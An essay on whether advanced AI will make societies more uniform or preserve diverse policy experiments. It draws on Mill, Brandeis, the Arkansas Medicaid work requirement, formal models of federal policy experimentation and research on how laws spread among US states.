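# Will Advanced AI Make Societies More Alike or Preserve Diverse Social Experiments?

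## How societies learn by being different

A social experiment is any new law, institution or way of life that one group tries while others do not. People rarely plan these as experiments. A government raises the school-leaving age, or a religious community pools its property, while the neighbours carry on as before, and after some years people can compare the two. When somebody plans the comparison, usually by choosing at random who gets the new policy, the experiment is a controlled trial. Most of what people know about how to run a society came from unplanned experiments.

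Advanced AI could disturb this process in two ways. If a few governments or firms use AI to make decisions that thousands of councils, companies and families make now, fewer groups will be able to experiment. If those thousands still decide for themselves but consult the same AI system, they may all end up doing the same thing. Civilization could then lose some of its ability to find better arrangements, though AI might make up the loss, for instance by predicting results without a trial or by running a wide range of trials itself.

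"Advanced AI" means systems that can do most of the work people now hire experts to do. The systems available in December 2026 can do some of it. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. More than a billion people use them.

Early evidence points in both directions. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026), a model of how culture evolves, assumes that AI narrows what people learn from one another, but notes that support for this assumption is still indirect. In the game of Go, however, AI added variety. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues report in *Machine Culture* that professional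 players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, then suddenly got better after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Some of the players' new moves resembled neither older human play nor the program's own. But Go players learn within a day who won, while societies get no such quick, clear result from something like a pension system.

### Mill and Brandeis

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made a classic case that differences help people discover things. He argued that people are fallible and that most of what they take for truth is half-truth, so it is useful to have several opinions in circulation. For the same reason, he called for "different experiments of living", in which people would test the worth of ways of life in practice, at their own risk and without injuring others. He expected only a few people to hit on anything that improved on established practice,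 and he thought the rest of society could not see the use of originality until it saw the results.

He did give custom some weight, as a record of what earlier people had learned. But their experience may have been narrow, they may have misinterpreted it, or they may have interpreted it correctly and formed a custom that does not suit the person now asked to follow it.

Mill wrote mostly about individuals, and his readers disagree about how far his argument applies beyond them. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, describes two interpretations. For Elizabeth Anderson, an experiment in living tests one person's idea of a good life. Her model case is Mill himself, whose strict utilitarian upbringing ended in a mental crisis that the theory behind it could neither explain nor cure. Ryan Muldoon treats the experiments as a continuing collective process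 in which people with different values work out new ways of living together. Gaus (2018) goes further and treats moral disagreement itself as a resource that helps free societies discover better ways to live. The collective interpretation is the relevant one when AI changes how whole societies make decisions.

Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, applied this idea to governments in his dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). A 1925 Oklahoma law required a licence to make or sell ice, and let a state commission refuse one wherever existing sellers already met the demand. A licensed company sued Liebmann, a competitor without one. The majority struck the law down and added that a state cannot justify infringing a constitutional liberty by calling the law an experiment.

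Brandeis was far from sure that the Oklahoma approach was wise. Writing in the Depression, he reported that some businessmen wanted similar limits on entry across whole industries. He called the objections obvious and grave, and said nobody knew whether the idea was sound. Because of that uncertainty, he thought a state should be allowed to test it. He considered it a happy feature of federalism that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country.

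The best-known defence of state experiments comes from a case in which the court stopped one. Giberson (2012) points out the further irony that Oklahoma's experiment was to forbid ice sellers from experimenting. Variety among states can reduce variety within them, so the number of experiments a society is running depends on the level at which one counts.

### Four steps, and how each can fail

Societies need more than differences to learn from one another. In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) wrote that a society should try out new programmes, learn whether they work, and then retain, imitate, modify or discard them. This process can be divided into four steps.

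1. Variation: some group does something that others are not doing.
2. Judging: people find out what the new arrangement did, as distinct from what would have happened anyway.
3. Copying: other groups take up what worked and leave what did not.
4. Reversal: a group that has made a mistake can undo it.

The first three resemble the variation, selection and transmission that Brinkmann and colleagues borrow from evolutionary theory. Reversal needs to be listed separately because defective laws, unlike defective organisms, do not die out on their own and have to be repealed.

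A recent American health policy shows all four under strain. The states run Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, under federal rules. In June 2018 Arkansas began to require enrollees aged 30 to 49 to spend 80 hours a month on work, training or community service, unless they were exempt. They had to report online every month, and *How Will Medicaid Work Requirements Affect American Healthcare?* records that those who failed to comply for three months within a year lost their insurance.

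There was little variation from the beginning. Many states obtained federal approval for work requirements, but only Arkansas and Georgia ever put one into effect, according to *The role of nonfinancial factors*. One reason governments hold back is free-riding, in which they wait for others to bear the burden of a trial and then copy the result.

The next step was to evaluate the rule, and here Arkansas did better than most. The American Hospital Association (2019) summarized a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which found that thousands of adults lost coverage in the first six months and that employment did not change. *The role of nonfinancial factors* cites another estimate, that coverage fell by more than ten percentage points relative to other states and other age groups. The comparison matters because, as *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* observes, some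 people on welfare find jobs without a programme's help. A count of new jobs in Arkansas alone would have credited the rule with those jobs too.

Even so, the result is a limited guide to what would happen elsewhere. Unemployment in Arkansas was 3.7% or lower throughout. The national rate has been above 3.7% in 89% of months since 2000, according to Brookings' *How would implementing an Arkansas-style work requirement affect Medicaid enrollment*. More people might lose coverage in a weaker economy. The study's lead author, Benjamin Sommers, also said that people usually lost insurance because the process confused them or they had never heard of the requirement. The result therefore partly reflects Arkansas's reporting system, as well as the principle of asking people to work.

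Politicians often judge policies on much worse evidence. Campbell's example is a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Traffic deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. But the state had acted because 1955 was a record year, and the figure after a record tends to be lower even without a new policy. Deaths had changed by similar amounts in earlier years with no crackdown. Campbell concluded that the policy probably did some good, though much less than the governor claimed. He argued that officials rarely want a stricter test because they sell a reform as certain to succeed and then have too much to lose from learning that it failed. He proposed that they commit to solving the problem, by saying from the outset that they would try Policy A for five years and switch to Policy B if nothing improved.

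Congress then copied the policy in a 2025 law that requires every state that has extended Medicaid to more low-income adults to run a work requirement by January 1, 2027 (Arkansas Governor's Office, *Arkansas Food Assistance Information*). Axios' report on the law, *Medicaid work rules coming nationwide, echoing Arkansas rollout* (2025), noted that the main result in Arkansas had been lost coverage. This looks like imitation without learning, but AcademyHealth (2026) lists two arguments for the policy. The federal health department estimates that it could reduce the number of people in poverty by 1.6 to 2.9 million by drawing more of them into work, and the Paragon Health Institute argues that it restores Medicaid to a targeted safety net. The estimate is a forecast, and the Arkansas employment figures count against it, though not decisively after so short a trial. Paragon's argument is about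 what Medicaid is for, which employment figures can't settle. People who disagree about what counts as success will draw different lessons from the same experiment.

Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement proved reversible in 2019, when a federal judge halted it after about ten months. The state later wrote a milder version, which would move people who didn't comply to a more basic form of Medicaid and keep them insured. That version is gone. The one Arkansas has announced under the new federal law covers ages 19 to 64 and takes coverage away from people who don't comply. Researchers could measure the effects of the first trial because they could compare Arkansas with neighbouring states without the rule, but most of those comparisons will disappear once the rule applies in every state with expanded Medicaid. Congress can still repeal the law. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which an arrangement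 has become very hard to change for a very long time.

### Centralization and homogenization

The Medicaid law moved a decision from the states to Washington, which is centralization, and made the states more alike, which is homogenization. The two often happen together, but either can happen without the other.

| | Groups differ | Groups are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Many units decide | European nations, as Mill saw them, each following its own path | Independent legislatures that all copy the same bill |
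| A centre decides | A federal government that approves different state versions of one programme | One national work requirement |

A central authority can also maintain variety. Arkansas imposed its work requirement on people who already had insurance, whereas Georgia, in 2023, attached one to an expansion of eligibility. Both needed federal permission, so the federal government was in effect supervising two different trials. *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026) describes a purer case, AlphaStar, a game-playing AI system whose designers trained hundreds or thousands of competing agents in a virtual league, all within a single algorithm with one overall objective. The essay tentatively concludes that one AI-run authority could explore in this way as well as many independent societies do, while avoiding the duplicated effort of separate explorers who have the same idea. Its main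 doubt concerns the authority's judgment, because the authority would have to keep trying paths it believed to be bad, and a slight error in its standard of evaluation would affect every trial. Independent societies also make many errors, but their errors can differ.

Mill worried that societies could become uniform without a ruler imposing it. In his example, everyone must dress like other people, though the fashion may change once or twice a year. Custom of this sort permits change "provided all change together", so a society can keep changing while running only one experiment at a time. Mill blamed education, trade, easier travel and the growing power of public opinion, which gave people the same things to read and the same hopes and fears. A single AI adviser consulted everywhere would be another such influence.

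In the last pages of *On Liberty*, Mill proposes spreading power as widely as efficiency allows while gathering knowledge as centrally as possible. Local officers would run local affairs. A central body would have the right to know everything they did, would pass on what each place had learned, and could compel them only to obey the law. But sharing results well also speeds up copying, so a society that learns very efficiently from its differences may lose them. Mill did not resolve this difficulty, though he had already named better communication among the causes of growing sameness.

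### What differences are worth apart from discovery

The discussion so far treats diversity as a way to learn, but Mill also valued it for two other reasons. First, he thought a way of living that helps one person can hinder another, just as the same shoes don't fit everyone. Second, he thought people develop judgment and character only by making choices, so a person of ordinary sense does best to lay out his life in "his own mode", even if another mode is better in itself.

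If somebody already knew what was best, societies would no longer need diversity to discover it. Diversity would still matter for fit, because people who differ are best served by more than one arrangement, and for autonomy, because obeying a correct answer is not the same as choosing it. Mill thought the discovery argument held only until people were "much more capable than at present" of seeing all sides of the truth. Very capable AI might bring that time closer. Mill put no such limit on the argument from choice. He wrote that even if automatons in human form could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, it would be a considerable loss to exchange living people for them.

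The values can also conflict. Robert Owen, the industrialist who ran the mill village of New Lanark in the early nineteenth century, housed, schooled and disciplined his workers according to a plan they had not designed, and presented the village as an experiment. The village was very profitable, but as Schliesser recounts, Owen published no protocols or data, declared his principles valid for all times and persons, and proposed to apply them to the whole nation from the top down.

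The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed setting up charter cities, new cities with their own institutions, for almost every social structure anyone can imagine, including Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist ones, to see which does best. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) objected that cities where people live are not laboratories, and that the idea goes against centuries of experience with democracy and institution-building. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), MacAskill emphasizes consent, with the best societies winning out because individuals freely choose them. He compares this with Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue their own visions, nobody can impose one on others, and anyone may leave. A right to leave answers much of the objection for adults with savings and somewhere to go, but less of it for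 their children or for anyone who cannot afford to move.

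## Why independent governments may experiment too little

Free-riding may help explain why so few states tried a Medicaid work requirement. Economists have built formal models of when free-riding discourages governments from experimenting and what might overcome it. Brandeis wrote of a "courageous" state without saying what would make it courageous. Wiseman and Owen observe in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* that the image of states as laboratories still dominates American debate, even though scholars increasingly recognize the incentives against experimenting.

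In *Risk Taking and Reelection*, Rose-Ackerman (1980) began the formal analysis by replacing the courageous state with politicians who want to keep their jobs. Later economists differ in how they describe her result. In *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, Cai and Treisman (2007) credit her with showing that uncoordinated local governments free-ride on one another and waste effort on duplicate trials. In *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, Strumpf (2002) says that voters in her model compare their politicians with those in neighbouring jurisdictions, but that the politicians do not react to what their neighbours do.

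Fear of failure can stop a government from experimenting even when it has no neighbour to copy. Cai and Treisman consider voters who judge politicians by results and give no credit for a sensible risk that failed. Suppose a mayor has a 60% chance of re-election if she leaves things alone, and a new policy has a 50% chance of working. If success would secure her re-election but she could not recover from failure before the vote, experimenting cuts her chance of staying in office from 60% to 50%. She will refuse, even when the possible benefit to voters justifies the risk.

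When Strumpf adds rivalry between governors to his model, they may experiment more, as politicians sometimes claim, or less. He quotes Tommy Thompson, then governor of Wisconsin, who said in 1998 that governors were "so darn competitive" that none would let a neighbour get ahead on welfare. Governors in the model experiment more if voters reward the one whose new policy did best. But if voters reward whoever has the best results this year, governors experiment less than they would without rivalry, because a familiar policy is the safer way to win.

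### When a central government tries more

Strumpf's basic model has two regions and two periods. In each period, a region uses either a familiar policy, with a known payoff of zero, or an untried one. The untried policy's payoff has a lasting part, which nobody observes directly, and a random part that changes every period. The lasting parts are correlated across regions, so each region can learn something from the other's trial.

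A region may want to try a policy that it expects to be slightly worse than the familiar one, because it can drop the policy after one period if it turns out badly and keep it if it turns out well. A trial is therefore more valuable when its outcome is more uncertain. But a neighbour's trial supplies some of the same information, so for nearly all values of the model's parameters, each region becomes less willing to experiment as its neighbour becomes more likely to do so. Strumpf concentrates on cases in which a region would experiment if it were sure the other would not, and wait if it were sure the other would.

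A central government that decides for both regions has no other government's experiment to wait for, and it counts the benefits in both. In Strumpf's model, however, it must use the same policy everywhere. He finds that it experiments more than independent regions do when the correlation between the regions is above some positive threshold, but not below it. When regions are similar, one policy is more likely to suit both, and the central government can more easily tell a lasting effect from luck because it sees the policy tried twice under similar conditions. Independent regions experiment less when they are similar, because they learn more by watching each other and so have more reason to wait. Adding regions lowers the threshold, because a national trial then produces more observations and each independent region has more neighbours to wait for.

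More trials are not always better, because a central government that must try a policy in both regions or in neither may impose it on a region it suits badly. It may also give up a trial that only one region should have run.

When there are two untried policies, however, Strumpf shows that independent regions can learn more than the centre, even if they are almost identical. The centre still tries one policy at a time. A region whose neighbour is trying policy A can learn about A by watching, so it may learn more by trying B. Free-riding, which discouraged experiments before, now leads regions to try different policies. Strumpf offers this as a new basis for Brandeis's idea.

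### Which policies independent governments try

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, working paper 2013, journal article 2015) models governments that choose which policy to develop as well as whether to experiment. Two districts prefer somewhat different policies. For example, they may disagree about how far a health reform should rely on markets. The model places policies on a line, with the districts' ideal policies a distance h apart, and has three stages.

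1. Each district picks a point on the line, which is its policy.
2. Each decides whether to experiment with that policy at a cost k. An experiment succeeds with probability p, whatever happens next door, and success raises the policy's value by 1.
3. Both districts see the results, and each adopts either its own policy or its neighbour's.

A district's payoff is

u = I − c(d) − Jk

where I is 1 if the policy it adopts has succeeded and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the district experimented and 0 otherwise. The distance between the adopted policy and the district's ideal is d, and c(d) is the cost of living with that distance. This cost is zero at the ideal point and grows faster the further away the policy lies. The model assumes that p is greater than k, so a district with no neighbour would always experiment.

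Take two districts with the same ideal policy, a success probability of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3. One district's payoffs are as follows.

| | Neighbour experiments | Neighbour waits |
|---|---|---|
| This district experiments | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| This district waits | 0.50 | 0 |

If the neighbour experiments, a district that waits has a 50% chance of a success to copy, worth 0.5. If the district experiments too, the chance that at least one trial succeeds rises to 75%, but subtracting the trial's cost of 0.3 leaves it with 0.45, so it waits. The neighbour still experiments, because 0.2 is better than nothing. Free-riding therefore cuts the number of trials from two to one. The two districts together get 0.7 when one experiments and would get 0.9 if both did. A second trial would raise each district's chance of having a successful policy by 0.25. The combined gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.3,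 but the district deciding whether to run the trial counts only its own gain of 0.25. In general, two identical districts run too few trials whenever the cost of a trial, k, lies between p(1 − p) and twice that amount.

Districts are less tempted to wait for a neighbour to experiment when their preferences differ, because a neighbour's success is less useful to a district that dislikes the policy. Callander and Harstad (2012) give the example of California, which they say experiments with liberal policies because no other state will do it first.

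The same differences make each success less useful to others. The pair benefits most if each district experiments with a policy slightly closer to its neighbour's taste than its own ideal is. If a district's loss is proportional to the square of a policy's distance from its ideal, each should move p(1 − p)h toward the other. The factor p(1 − p) is the probability that a given district succeeds while its neighbour fails, the only case in which the neighbour gains from the move. This probability is at most a quarter, so the two experiments should never meet in the middle.

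In equilibrium, fairly similar districts move their policies apart instead. In the table, p is still 0.5 and k is still 0.3, the ideal policies are 0.4 apart, and the loss from distance equals the distance squared.

| | Gap between the two policies | Payoff to each if both experiment | Payoff to one that waits instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the pair: each moves 0.10 toward the other | 0.20 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
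| Each stays at its ideal | 0.40 | 0.410 | 0.420 |
| Equilibrium: each moves 0.05 away from the other | 0.50 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

When both districts stay at their ideal policies, each gets a slightly higher payoff from waiting than from experimenting. If one waits, the other must experiment alone, for a payoff of 0.2. A district can discourage its neighbour from waiting by making its own policy a little less attractive to copy. In equilibrium, each district moves its policy just far enough from its ideal that the other no longer does better by waiting. Both would be better off if they agreed to experiment with their ideal policies, but neither could rely on the other to keep the agreement.

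The closer the districts' ideal policies are, the further apart they must move their actual policies to keep each other experimenting. With these numbers, once the ideals are less than about 0.19 apart, moving apart is no longer worthwhile and only one district experiments. Districts can therefore be worse off when they are more similar. If their ideals are about 0.45 apart, both can experiment without distorting their policies, and their combined payoff is 0.8, compared with 0.7 for identical districts.

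The argument does not depend on the deterrence result, which is the least believable part of the theory if taken literally. It is hard to picture a legislature choosing a worse law so that its neighbours will not copy it. Callander gave Andrews (2015), a writer for Stanford's business school, a milder version in which states do not care much about one another, so each picks the policy that fits it perfectly over one that would be acceptable to both. That indifference is enough to keep districts from choosing more similar policies, which makes their experiments less useful than they could be.

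### Harmonizing after the trials

Callander and Harstad propose a weak central government as a remedy. It intervenes only at the third stage, when it imposes one of the two policies on both districts. If only one policy has succeeded, the central government picks that one. Otherwise it picks the policy closer to the national median voter, whose position nobody knows in advance.

Harmonizing policies after the trials does harm. If both trials succeeded, one district has to give up a policy that works and suits it. If both failed, one district has to replace its own failed policy with its neighbour's. Harmonization may help earlier, because districts that expect it compete to have their own policy chosen. Callander and Harstad call this a policy tournament with a negative prize, since the loser must adopt the winner's policy.

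The tournament strengthens the incentive to experiment only when trials are more likely to fail than to succeed. If the neighbour fails, a district that succeeds gets a better policy and avoids the risk of having the neighbour's failed policy imposed on it. If the neighbour succeeds too, the district keeps its own successful policy only half the time, whereas an independent district would always keep it. At p = 0.5 these effects cancel out, so late harmonization leaves the incentive in the example above unchanged and adds the disadvantages of uniformity.

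In their numerical example, p is one third, k is one quarter and the loss from distance is again the distance squared. Late harmonization does better than independence if the districts' ideal policies are between 0.24 and 0.35 apart. When they are 0.3 apart, independent districts each move about 0.27 beyond their ideal policies and get a payoff of 0.18. If they expect harmonization later, they each move only 0.13 and get 0.21. When the ideal policies are 0.4 apart, independence is better again.

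The result also depends on the number of districts. Callander and Harstad find that independence is always better once there are at least 1/p districts, where p is a policy's chance of success, because another district is then likely to succeed and a district's own success counts for less. In their numerical example, adding a third district reverses the result. With fifty states, the tournament could help only for policies with less than a 2% chance of success. Late harmonization regains its advantage if districts benefit enough from having the same policy, for instance because they can keep improving it together.

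These limits matter for the real example that Callander gave Andrews, the Affordable Care Act of 2010, in which Congress adopted elements of a Massachusetts scheme for near-universal health insurance. The states had not agreed beforehand to adopt whichever scheme worked best. Callander argues that the American constitution implicitly creates the expectation that the best scheme will be adopted, since federal power has tended to grow. That may be so, but a tournament encourages experiments only in states that expect it, and the result for two districts does not easily extend to fifty states.

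A payment from the copier to the innovator works better in the model. For the identical districts with p = 0.5 and k = 0.3, a payment of 0.1 makes waiting worth no more than experimenting. A district that waits then keeps 0.9 from a copied success, so both choices are worth 0.45. If somebody can set the payment correctly, independent districts reach the best possible outcome. Late harmonization never does, because it forces uniformity on districts that differ. Making policies harder to copy can also help by making waiting less attractive, but it reduces what the neighbour gets from a success.

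The basic model stops after the third stage, so it leaves out a lasting drawback of harmonization: when all districts do the same thing, nobody can compare alternatives. Callander and Harstad acknowledge that an issue tends to stagnate once the centre takes it over. They conjecture that a central government hands power back when it runs short of ideas, as they think Washington did with welfare in the 1990s. If the conjecture is right, late harmonization would be one phase of a cycle. If the centre is slow to return power, societies would get a better round of experiments but fewer rounds afterwards.

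### A central government that can vary its policies

In both of these models the centre imposes one policy everywhere, and much of the case for independent experiments depends on that assumption. Strumpf defends it on four grounds. In many countries the constitution protects local powers. Voters in a region that got the least promising experiment would try to block it. A centre may not be able to monitor and evaluate many policies at once. And central policies in industrialized countries, he says, are almost always uniform.

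Cai and Treisman reject the last claim. Even Stalin's government provided schooling in local languages in the non-Russian republics, and Britain has separate legal systems for England and Scotland. In the 1970s the Soviet leadership let Eduard Shevardnadze, then party chief in Georgia, try Hungarian-style reforms of farm management. Output rose sharply, and the scheme became the model for new agricultural associations across the Soviet Union. In the five years to 2003, Britain ran well over a hundred local pilot schemes. If a central government can vary its policies, the question is whether it has better reasons to do so than independent governments.

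Their model has three districts and two periods, and under central government a candidate needs to win only two of the districts. Suppose a successful policy yields 1 per period, a failed one loses 2, and a district that copies a success gets half its value. If the policy has a 45% chance of success, a district that tries it loses 0.65 on average in the first period and gains 0.45 in the second, when it can keep a success or drop a failure. No independent district will try the policy, because it would expect a net loss of 0.2. But the other two districts would gain an average of 0.225 each from being able to copy a success, so the country would be better off by 0.25.

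A candidate for central office can beat a rival who proposes no experiments by proposing one, because two of the three districts prefer her plan. The rival can respond with a plan of his own, and the competition ends with both candidates choosing at random among plans. On average, these plans put the trial in one district, so the central government runs a trial that independent districts would not.

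The same reasoning applies when the trial is a bad idea. At a 35% chance of success, the experimenting district loses 0.6 and the others gain 0.175 each, a net loss to the country of 0.25. Independent districts rightly don't try the policy. Central candidates still propose it because the loss falls on voters whose support they don't need, whom Cai and Treisman describe as guinea pigs.

In this model, a centre usually runs at least as many experiments as independent districts do, and sometimes more than is good for the country. The difference grows with the number of districts, because the expected number of trials by independent districts levels off, while a centre runs trials in nearly half the districts or more, however many there are. But when a policy is very likely to work, for example, a centre may keep one district out of the trial so that it can benefit from the results, while independent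 districts might all try the policy. Independent districts may also run more of the experiments that harm their neighbours, such as relaxing pollution rules when the smog drifts into the next district.

Dropping the uniformity assumption also weakens Strumpf's result about several untried policies. If one policy looks more promising than the rest, independent districts may all try it and never test the others, some of which had a reasonable chance of working. A central government would assign different policies to different places. To learn how speed limits affect accidents, for example, it could space the limits evenly across the relevant range, where independent districts might cluster around a few values. Which result applies depends on whether the policies look equally promising. Strumpf's two policies do, so a region loses nothing by trying the one its neighbour has not tried. When there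 is a clear favourite, regions no longer have that reason to try different policies.

In this account, decentralization is still useful because it protects people from experiments, which is nearly the opposite of the use Brandeis described. Cai and Treisman note that Chief Justice William Taft wrote in 1921 that the US constitution was meant to prevent experiments with fundamental rights. They acknowledge that they leave out some advantages of local government. Local officials may know more about local conditions, and may carry out a policy they chose themselves more faithfully than one from the capital.

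Their historical evidence is suggestive at best. The United States was 23rd among 30 rich countries to pass national laws on old-age pensions, disability benefits and benefits for survivors, and would come only about 18th if the first state laws counted. But countries adopt pensions late for many reasons, and the date of a first law does not measure how many experiments came before it. The Canadian case is more instructive. The federal government tried to introduce health insurance before Saskatchewan did so in the late 1940s. It tried during the Depression, when the country's highest constitutional tribunal ruled that the subject belonged to the provinces, and again in 1945, when it could not get the provinces to agree. Saskatchewan's program therefore doesn't by itself prove that federalism produces more experiments, because when provinces can block national experiments, any that happen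 will start in the provinces.

Even governments with strong incentives to search for good policies can also have trouble finding them. In *Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions*, Kollman, Miller and Page (2000) used mathematical and computational models to study organizations whose subunits search for solutions in parallel and then combine their findings. The benefit of parallel search first rises and then falls as the problem gets harder, which Callander and Harstad summarize as an advantage for decentralized search on moderately complex problems. This is probably because one competent searcher can solve an easy problem, while even many searchers seldom find anything worth sharing on a very hard one.

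Cai and Treisman object that even the most centralized state can order its agents to search in parallel by different methods, so this work compares ways of searching rather than constitutions. A central government could give that order, but it might find it hard to keep funding searches that it expects to fail, which was also the main doubt about the AlphaStar proposal.

### What AI could change in these models

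None of these economists was writing about AI, so what follows is inference from their assumptions.

AI may well make it cheaper to draft, administer and evaluate a policy, which could lower k, the cost of an experiment. In the example of identical districts, the problem disappears once k falls below 0.25, because each district then gains from experimenting whatever its neighbour does. But k also includes whatever people lose by giving up an arrangement that already works, and officials' fear of a public failure raises it further, even if drafting becomes cheaper. AI could also make it easier to find and copy what others have done, which in Callander and Harstad's model strengthens the temptation to wait, so the net effect could be more experimentation or less.

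If AI makes people in different places want more similar things, it reduces h. Each successful experiment is then more useful elsewhere, but independent governments also have more reason to wait for others to experiment first. More similar values could therefore reduce the number of experiments even if every government kept all its powers.

AI could also propose new policies for governments to try. If many of these look equally promising, Strumpf's result suggests that independent governments would try different ones. But the new proposals would add little variety if every government consulted the same AI system and it ranked the same policy first for all of them, because that is closer to the case in which every district tries the favourite and nobody tests the rest.

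Finally, AI might help a central government monitor and evaluate different policies in different places. The difficulty of doing so was one of Strumpf's reasons for assuming uniformity. If AI eased it, the model in which a central government varies its policies would apply to more countries. Those countries could expect more trials than independent governments would run, some imposed on districts whose votes the government does not need. Strumpf's other reasons would largely remain, since better software does not give a government the legal power to treat regions differently or make a region willing to accept the least promising trial.

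## Whether American states learn from one another

In Callander and Harstad's model, a district sees how its neighbour's trial turned out and copies the policy if it worked. The American states are a good place to check whether real governments do this. Their fifty legislatures face many of the same problems, and since at least the 1960s political scientists have studied which laws each one passed and when.

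Most of this research is about policy diffusion, in which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Brandeis's argument depends on a narrower process, policy learning, in which a government adopts a policy because it has seen how well the policy worked elsewhere. *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke 2026) reviews 25 years of one journal's articles on the subject and reports that scholars agree states routinely look to one another, but that questions persist about the mechanisms.

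### Why adoption dates prove so little

A state that bans smoking in restaurants two years after its neighbour did may have learned from the neighbour's results. It may also have faced the same problem and reached the same answer separately. Or it may have been competing with its neighbour, as states do when they match a tax cut, or imitating a state it admires without asking what the ban achieved. Gilardi (2010) names competition, learning and social emulation as the main drivers of diffusion, and says the evidence usually can't separate them convincingly.

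*Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Karch, 2024) distinguishes learning whether a policy worked from learning whether it succeeded politically. Even a legislature that studies its neighbour closely may focus on political success, copying a law because lawmakers believe it will help them win re-election. A law that pleases voters can spread this way even if it achieves nothing.

In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) compared two versions of a model, one in which states learn only from their own experience and one in which they also learn from one another. In both, everyone knows how liberal or conservative a new policy is, but nobody knows how effective it is until some state tries it. A state that tries the policy in the first of two periods can keep it or drop it in the second.

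States that learn from one another and states that act independently look much alike from outside. Suppose eight moderate states each try a new job-training scheme and ignore the other seven. All eight will keep the scheme if it works and drop it if it fails. A researcher will later find successful policies in more states than failed ones, and will find that states with the same policy have similar politics. Both findings look like evidence of copying, although no state copied another. Volden and colleagues concluded that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

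The versions do differ in who experiments. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter*, moderate states experiment, because states at the extremes choose by ideology, however effective they expect the policy to be. When states can also watch one another, some moderates wait to free-ride on the others' experiments, and the range of states willing to go first narrows. In principle a researcher could look for that narrower range, but the student doubted that anyone could apply so fine a test in practice. Gilardi thought that the 2008 article might be too gloomy about the evidence, though he agreed that learning had been particularly elusive.

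### From neighbours to party allies

The largest recent study shows whose example states follow and how that has changed, though it doesn't solve this problem. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) traced 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020 across the 48 contiguous states. They took 549 of the laws from an existing database. The other 53 came from economics papers that had measured the effects of a state policy, which guards against a sample full of unimportant laws.

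They found that larger and richer states did not introduce new laws more often, although such states might more easily afford to work out a new policy. California ranks first, but Texas and Florida are in the middle and little Connecticut is near the top. States with a larger urban population did introduce more. Since 1990, states that vote Republican have also been more likely to originate laws that later spread among Republican states, and the same is true of Democratic states.

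To study how laws spread, DellaVigna and Kim estimated the chance, P, that a state without a given law adopts it in a given year:

log(P / (1 − P)) = η + ΠX + β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + β₃p₃ + β₄p₄

Here η is the law's general popularity in that decade, and ΠX covers the state's own features, such as its income. Each p measures how widely the law has been adopted among states that resemble this one in one respect: location, demographics and economy, presidential vote, or party control of the state government. Each β is the weight, estimated from the data, on that kind of resemblance.

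The measure p runs from −1 to +1. If 16 of the 47 other states already had the law and adoption were random, about five of those 16 would be among a given state's 15 nearest. When the actual number is five, p for distance is 0.01, so the law is no more common nearby than elsewhere. When it is ten, p is 0.998. All four measures have the same scale, so the weights are comparable.

| Similarity in | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
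|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Demographics and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Republican vote share | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control, for states under one party | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

A party controls a state when it holds the governorship and both houses of the legislature. In the 2010s, a state had about a 5% chance of adopting a typical law in a given year. A weight of 0.64 corresponds to a rise in that chance to about 9% if the law has become unusually common among states controlled by the same party. If the law is unusually common among nearby states, the chance rises to a little over 7%.

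Geography still influences adoption. Its weight has varied between 0.16 and 0.42 with no clear trend, and was highest in the most recent decade. But politics, a weak predictor until the 1990s, is now a stronger one. For states with divided governments, adoption by other divided states has no predictive value, which suggests that the parties themselves account for the influence of politics.

DellaVigna and Kim simulated how this change affects the spread of an imaginary law that California passes in 2000. With the 1990s weights, the law spreads through the West and to some similar states farther away, such as Florida. With the 2010s weights, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Democratic Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

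State decisions about Medicaid have become more partisan. When the programme began in 1966, joining was optional and the federal government paid between 50% and 83% of the cost. Twenty-six states joined within a year and nearly all within four, and how a state voted did not predict when it joined. The Affordable Care Act later offered states better terms for extending Medicaid to more low-income adults, with the federal government paying the full cost until 2016 and 90% afterwards. This time a state's Republican vote share predicted its decision very accurately. A larger share of the population stood to benefit in the Republican states that declined, so greater need in Democratic states can't explain the difference.

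Republican voters may not have wanted the expansion, however, even if they needed it. To test this across all the laws, DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of what each state's voters think about policy, along with figures on migration between states as a rough guide to the flow of information. For the years since 2000, the weight on distance fell from 0.22 to 0.09 and the weight on vote share from 0.41 to 0.29. So part of the apparent influence of neighbouring states comes from their having similar voters and exchanging residents. The weight on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. DellaVigna and Kim infer that parties are pushing these laws from the top down, beyond what voters ask for. General surveys can miss what people think about a particular law, so the weight on party control may still partly reflect voter demand.

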